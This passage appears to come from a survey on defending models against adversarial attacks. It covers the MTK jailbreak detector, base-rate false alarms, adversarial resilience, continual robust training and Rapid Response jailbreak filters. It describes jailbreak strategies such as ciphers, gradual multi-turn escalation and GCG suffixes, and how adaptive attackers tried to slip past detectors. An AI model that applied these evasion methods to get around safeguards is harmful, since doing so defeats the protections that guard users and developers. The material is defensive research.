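The calibrated model's error rate also depended heavily on how long the attacker searched. On SVHN, the best single run against it produced an error rate of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For a model with ordinary training, the rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take this as a sign that their model is harder to attack, but it also suggests that a longer search might find more errors. The experiments used small networks and are now mainly of historical interest.

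### Detecting jailbreaks without examples of them

A more recent detector looks for jailbreaks by following a prompt through a language model's layers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, start from the observation that a jailbreak contains a harmful request, yet the model ends up treating it as harmless. The model's internal representation of the prompt should therefore shift between the neighborhoods of harmful and harmless prompts. Their method, MTK, has three steps:

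1. It stores the model's representations of 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful prompts at every layer. None of them are jailbreaks.
2. For a new prompt, it ranks all 1,600 by distance at each layer and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones.
3. It compares this list of ranks with those of harmless prompts and flags the new prompt if its list is unusual.

If the ten nearest prompts at some layer are all harmless, their average rank is 5.5. If twenty harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the ten nearest harmless prompts have an average rank of at least 25.5. A quarter of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, like a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake, so that the detector doesn't treat alarming words as evidence of an attack.

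Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten jailbreak methods and four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random jailbreak as more unusual than a random harmless prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. The average for each model was between 0.92 and 0.95, and the lowest result for any one attack on any one model was 0.835. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

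The 2% may be too optimistic because the dangerous-sounding test prompts come from the same collection as those in the reference set. The jailbreaks also disguise requests from a collection that supplied some of the harmful references, but this overlap probably matters less, since using harmful references from a different collection gave almost the same average score.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew how the detector worked and used GCG to search for text that would break the model while moving the prompt's representation toward those of harmless prompts and away from those of harmful ones. Similar attacks adapted to each of four earlier detectors broke the model undetected 60% of the time on Llama-2 and 88% on Vicuna. Against MTK, the rates were 17% and 13%.

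This is a large improvement, but the test may overstate it. Ranks have no usable gradient, so the search had to optimize a substitute for what MTK measures. As with image defenses that hide their gradients, a successful attack could exist even if the search fails to find it. Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient search unreliable for language models, and an attack that revises the text directly could work using only the detector's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues concede that a stronger attack might stay close to harmless prompts at every layer.

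### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Detection and false-alarm rates can look good in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs. Among a million inputs, there are 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless inputs. The detector flags 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless inputs, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. In general,

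$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the detector could flag only about one harmless input in 10,500.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The next table applies MTK's measured rates for GCG to the same one million hypothetical inputs.

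| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 74 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |

Zhang and colleagues report that 99% of alarms at the two stricter settings are for real attacks, but half of their test prompts are attacks. A company that expects far fewer attacks has to recalculate the figure for its own traffic.

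With so many false alarms, blocking every flagged input would block many harmless ones, but a developer can still use the alarms to discover new attacks. In the first example, a reviewer who checks alarms at random finds about one real attack in every 106. If the attacker keeps using the same method, one real example may be enough to start fixing the defense. Finding a new type of attack will usually take longer, because many of the real alarms will come from attacks the developer already knows.

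### The argument for judging defenses by recovery

In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues argue that a single model is unlikely to resist all current and future attacks. Nobody can write down every change that leaves a picture recognizable, and researchers keep inventing new ones. The usual definition of robustness treats a successful attack as the end of the game, but a deployed system stays in use after an attack succeeds. They therefore want researchers to develop defenses that recover quickly, a property they call adversarial resilience. A resilient defense has to meet four conditions:

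- its error under known attacks stays below a limit δₖ;
- its error under a new attack stays below a higher limit δᵤ;
- within a time Δt, an update brings the error under the new attack below δₖ as well;
- its accuracy on unaltered inputs stays high throughout.

For example, a developer might accept an error rate of 40% under known attacks and 80% under a new one, and allow one day for the update. The limit for new attacks rules out a model that fails completely against every new attack, even if it can be repaired quickly. But the definition lets the developer choose these limits, so a claim of resilience means little unless it states them.

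The main evidence for the pessimistic premise is that defenses did very badly in the worst case on MultiRobustBench. This shows that the tested methods fail, but not that every future method will. The recommendation depends only on the weaker premise that a model deployed today will probably meet an attack it can't handle, which the results in the earlier sections support.

Recovering from an unknown attack is hardest when the developer has only the attacked inputs received after deployment. The developer then lacks the correct labels and original pictures, and may have too few examples for ordinary adversarial training. An attacker can also poison the retraining by submitting inputs designed to spoil it. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the developer learns how the new attack works and can apply it to existing training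 pictures.

In the easier problem, the time limit for an update starts when the developer learns of the attack. If an attacker uses a method for a year before anyone notices, that year doesn't count as recovery time. This definition suits experiments on retraining, but a company also has to measure how long attacks go unnoticed.

Once a developer has noticed an attack, a repair has four steps:

1. Reproduce the attack, to confirm that it works and find out why.
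2. Generate variants, so that the repair doesn't cover only the examples found.
3. Retrain the model, or train a filter that blocks such inputs.
4. Test the result on the new attack, older attacks and harmless inputs.

### Continual training of image classifiers

Some of the same researchers tested repeated updates in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on L2 noise, then introduced StAdv, L∞ noise and recoloring one at a time. After each new attack, they fine-tuned the model for 10 epochs, compared with 100 for the initial training.

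The main danger is forgetting. After the model trained on StAdv alone, its accuracy against L2 noise fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. After it then trained on L∞ noise alone, its accuracy against StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2%. To limit this, the researchers added a penalty on the distance between the class scores h of a clean picture x and those of its most different attacked version x′:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

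Here m is the number of training pictures and C is the set of changes the attack allows. The penalty resembles the earlier one on variation, but it measures distances from the clean picture instead of between two attacked versions. With this penalty, the two drops were smaller (69.8 → 62.2% and 61.5 → 47.3%).

Training on old attacks again also reduces forgetting. The table shows the final models, after all three updates.

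| Attacks used in each update | Accuracy against StAdv | Accuracy against any of the four | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 3.9% | 2.5% | 3.11 |
| Newest only, with penalty | 25.8% | 19.2% | 4.24 |
| One known attack per batch | 44.8% | 29.4% | 2.34 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 58.5% | 34.9% | 3.35 |
| Worst known attack for each picture | 57.5% | 36.0% | 8.45 |

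The penalty works best when the model also trains on old attacks. On CIFAR-10, this combination comes within about a point of the best worst-case accuracy. Its last update took less than half as long as training a new model on the worst of the four attacks, which took 61.1 hours and reached 37.4% worst-case accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, however, training from scratch gave better results than updating.

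The updates added less than the table suggests. With the penalty, the initial model already had 31.3% accuracy against any of the four attacks, although it had trained only on L2 noise. Three updates raised this to 34.9%, but the first, which added StAdv, temporarily lowered it to 15.3%, because accuracy against L∞ noise, still an unknown attack at that point, fell from 34.0% to 15.4%. An update can therefore weaken a model against attacks that nobody has found yet, and a test on known attacks and harmless inputs would miss this. Developers could catch some of these losses by reserving a few attack types for testing only.

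*Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) updates a defense using only a few examples of each new attack and little memory. The defense's performance leveled off as the number of attacks grew, which the paper takes as a sign that a defense might eventually need few further updates. This could happen if later attacks resemble earlier ones, but the result doesn't show that the defense would withstand an attack unlike any of them.

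### Rapid response to jailbreaks

A developer can defend a language model against a new attack without changing the model, by updating a filter that checks prompts before they reach it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such a filter learns from very few examples. The filters protected GPT-4o and two small open models against six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, long conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic, and prompts filled with examples of bad behavior.

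Their best method starts with one successful example of each attack strategy. Another language model summarizes how the example works and writes roughly 1,000 imitations of it for other harmful requests. The developer then fine-tunes the filter on these imitations and on harmless prompts. Unlike automated red-teaming, which looks for new attacks, this method aims to cover variants of a known one.

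Given one example of each attack strategy, the filter reduced attack success by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants. The variants changed more than the wording. For example, a filter trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes was tested on requests in Morse code. Much of the benefit came from also training the filter on imitations of the examples, which lowered the success rate for both groups combined from 12% to about 1.3%.

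Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that block similar prompts. These worked almost as well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on variants of those strategies, so a developer who tested the repair only on the reported attack might choose the wrong method.

The fine-tuned filter refused few additional harmless prompts, but this test was easy because the prompts came from a collection already screened for inappropriate content, and the filter had been trained on harmless prompts from the same collection. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder test. The main experiments trained the filter on all six strategies together, so they don't show whether training it on a seventh would weaken it against the first six. A developer can reduce that risk by storing the old imitations and including them in every update, as the image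 researchers did with old attacks.

The tests used unseen variants prepared in advance, and nobody adapted attacks to the updated filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the repair method might design attacks to exploit it. Their results show that a developer can quickly block one strategy and its close variants, but an attacker can still look for a strategy that the filter hasn't learned.

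### Noticing the attack and surviving the first harm

Retraining is only part of the time during which an attack works. If an attack succeeds r times a day, the number of successes before the repair is roughly

$$N = r\,(T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{repair}})$$

Suppose an unknown attack succeeds 50 times a day and the developer takes ten days to notice it. The attack succeeds 550 times in total if the repair takes one day, and 506 times if it takes three hours. If the developer notices after one day instead, the total is only 100, even with a one-day repair. The image experiments measured hours of training, but a real repair also includes reproducing the attack, testing the new version and releasing it.

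Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognize harmful answers after sending them, using checks that are too slow or expensive to run beforehand. Their benchmark uses another language model to identify harmful answers and treats its judgments as correct. In practice, such a check also raises false alarms, so the base-rate problem also applies when the developer reviews past answers. Peng and colleagues suggest rewarding outsiders who report jailbreaks, which can shorten the delay if honest testers find the same strategies as criminals.

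Defenses need quick updates because attackers can also move quickly. According to Peng and colleagues, people publicly broke circuit breakers and other new defenses within hours of their release. A three-hour update can keep up only if monitoring detects new attacks equally fast.

Even an immediate repair can't undo an attack that has already succeeded. On a social network, missing a harmful post for a day may do limited damage, since moderators can delete the post and block its copies. With face authentication, the first successful impersonation may already have given someone access to a bank account. For jailbreaks, rapid response is reasonable where misuse takes many exchanges with the model, or where attackers practice on minor requests first and so give the developer time to react. If a single answer is enough to cause serious harm, rapid response offers little protection, and the defense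 has to withstand the new attack the first time someone uses it.
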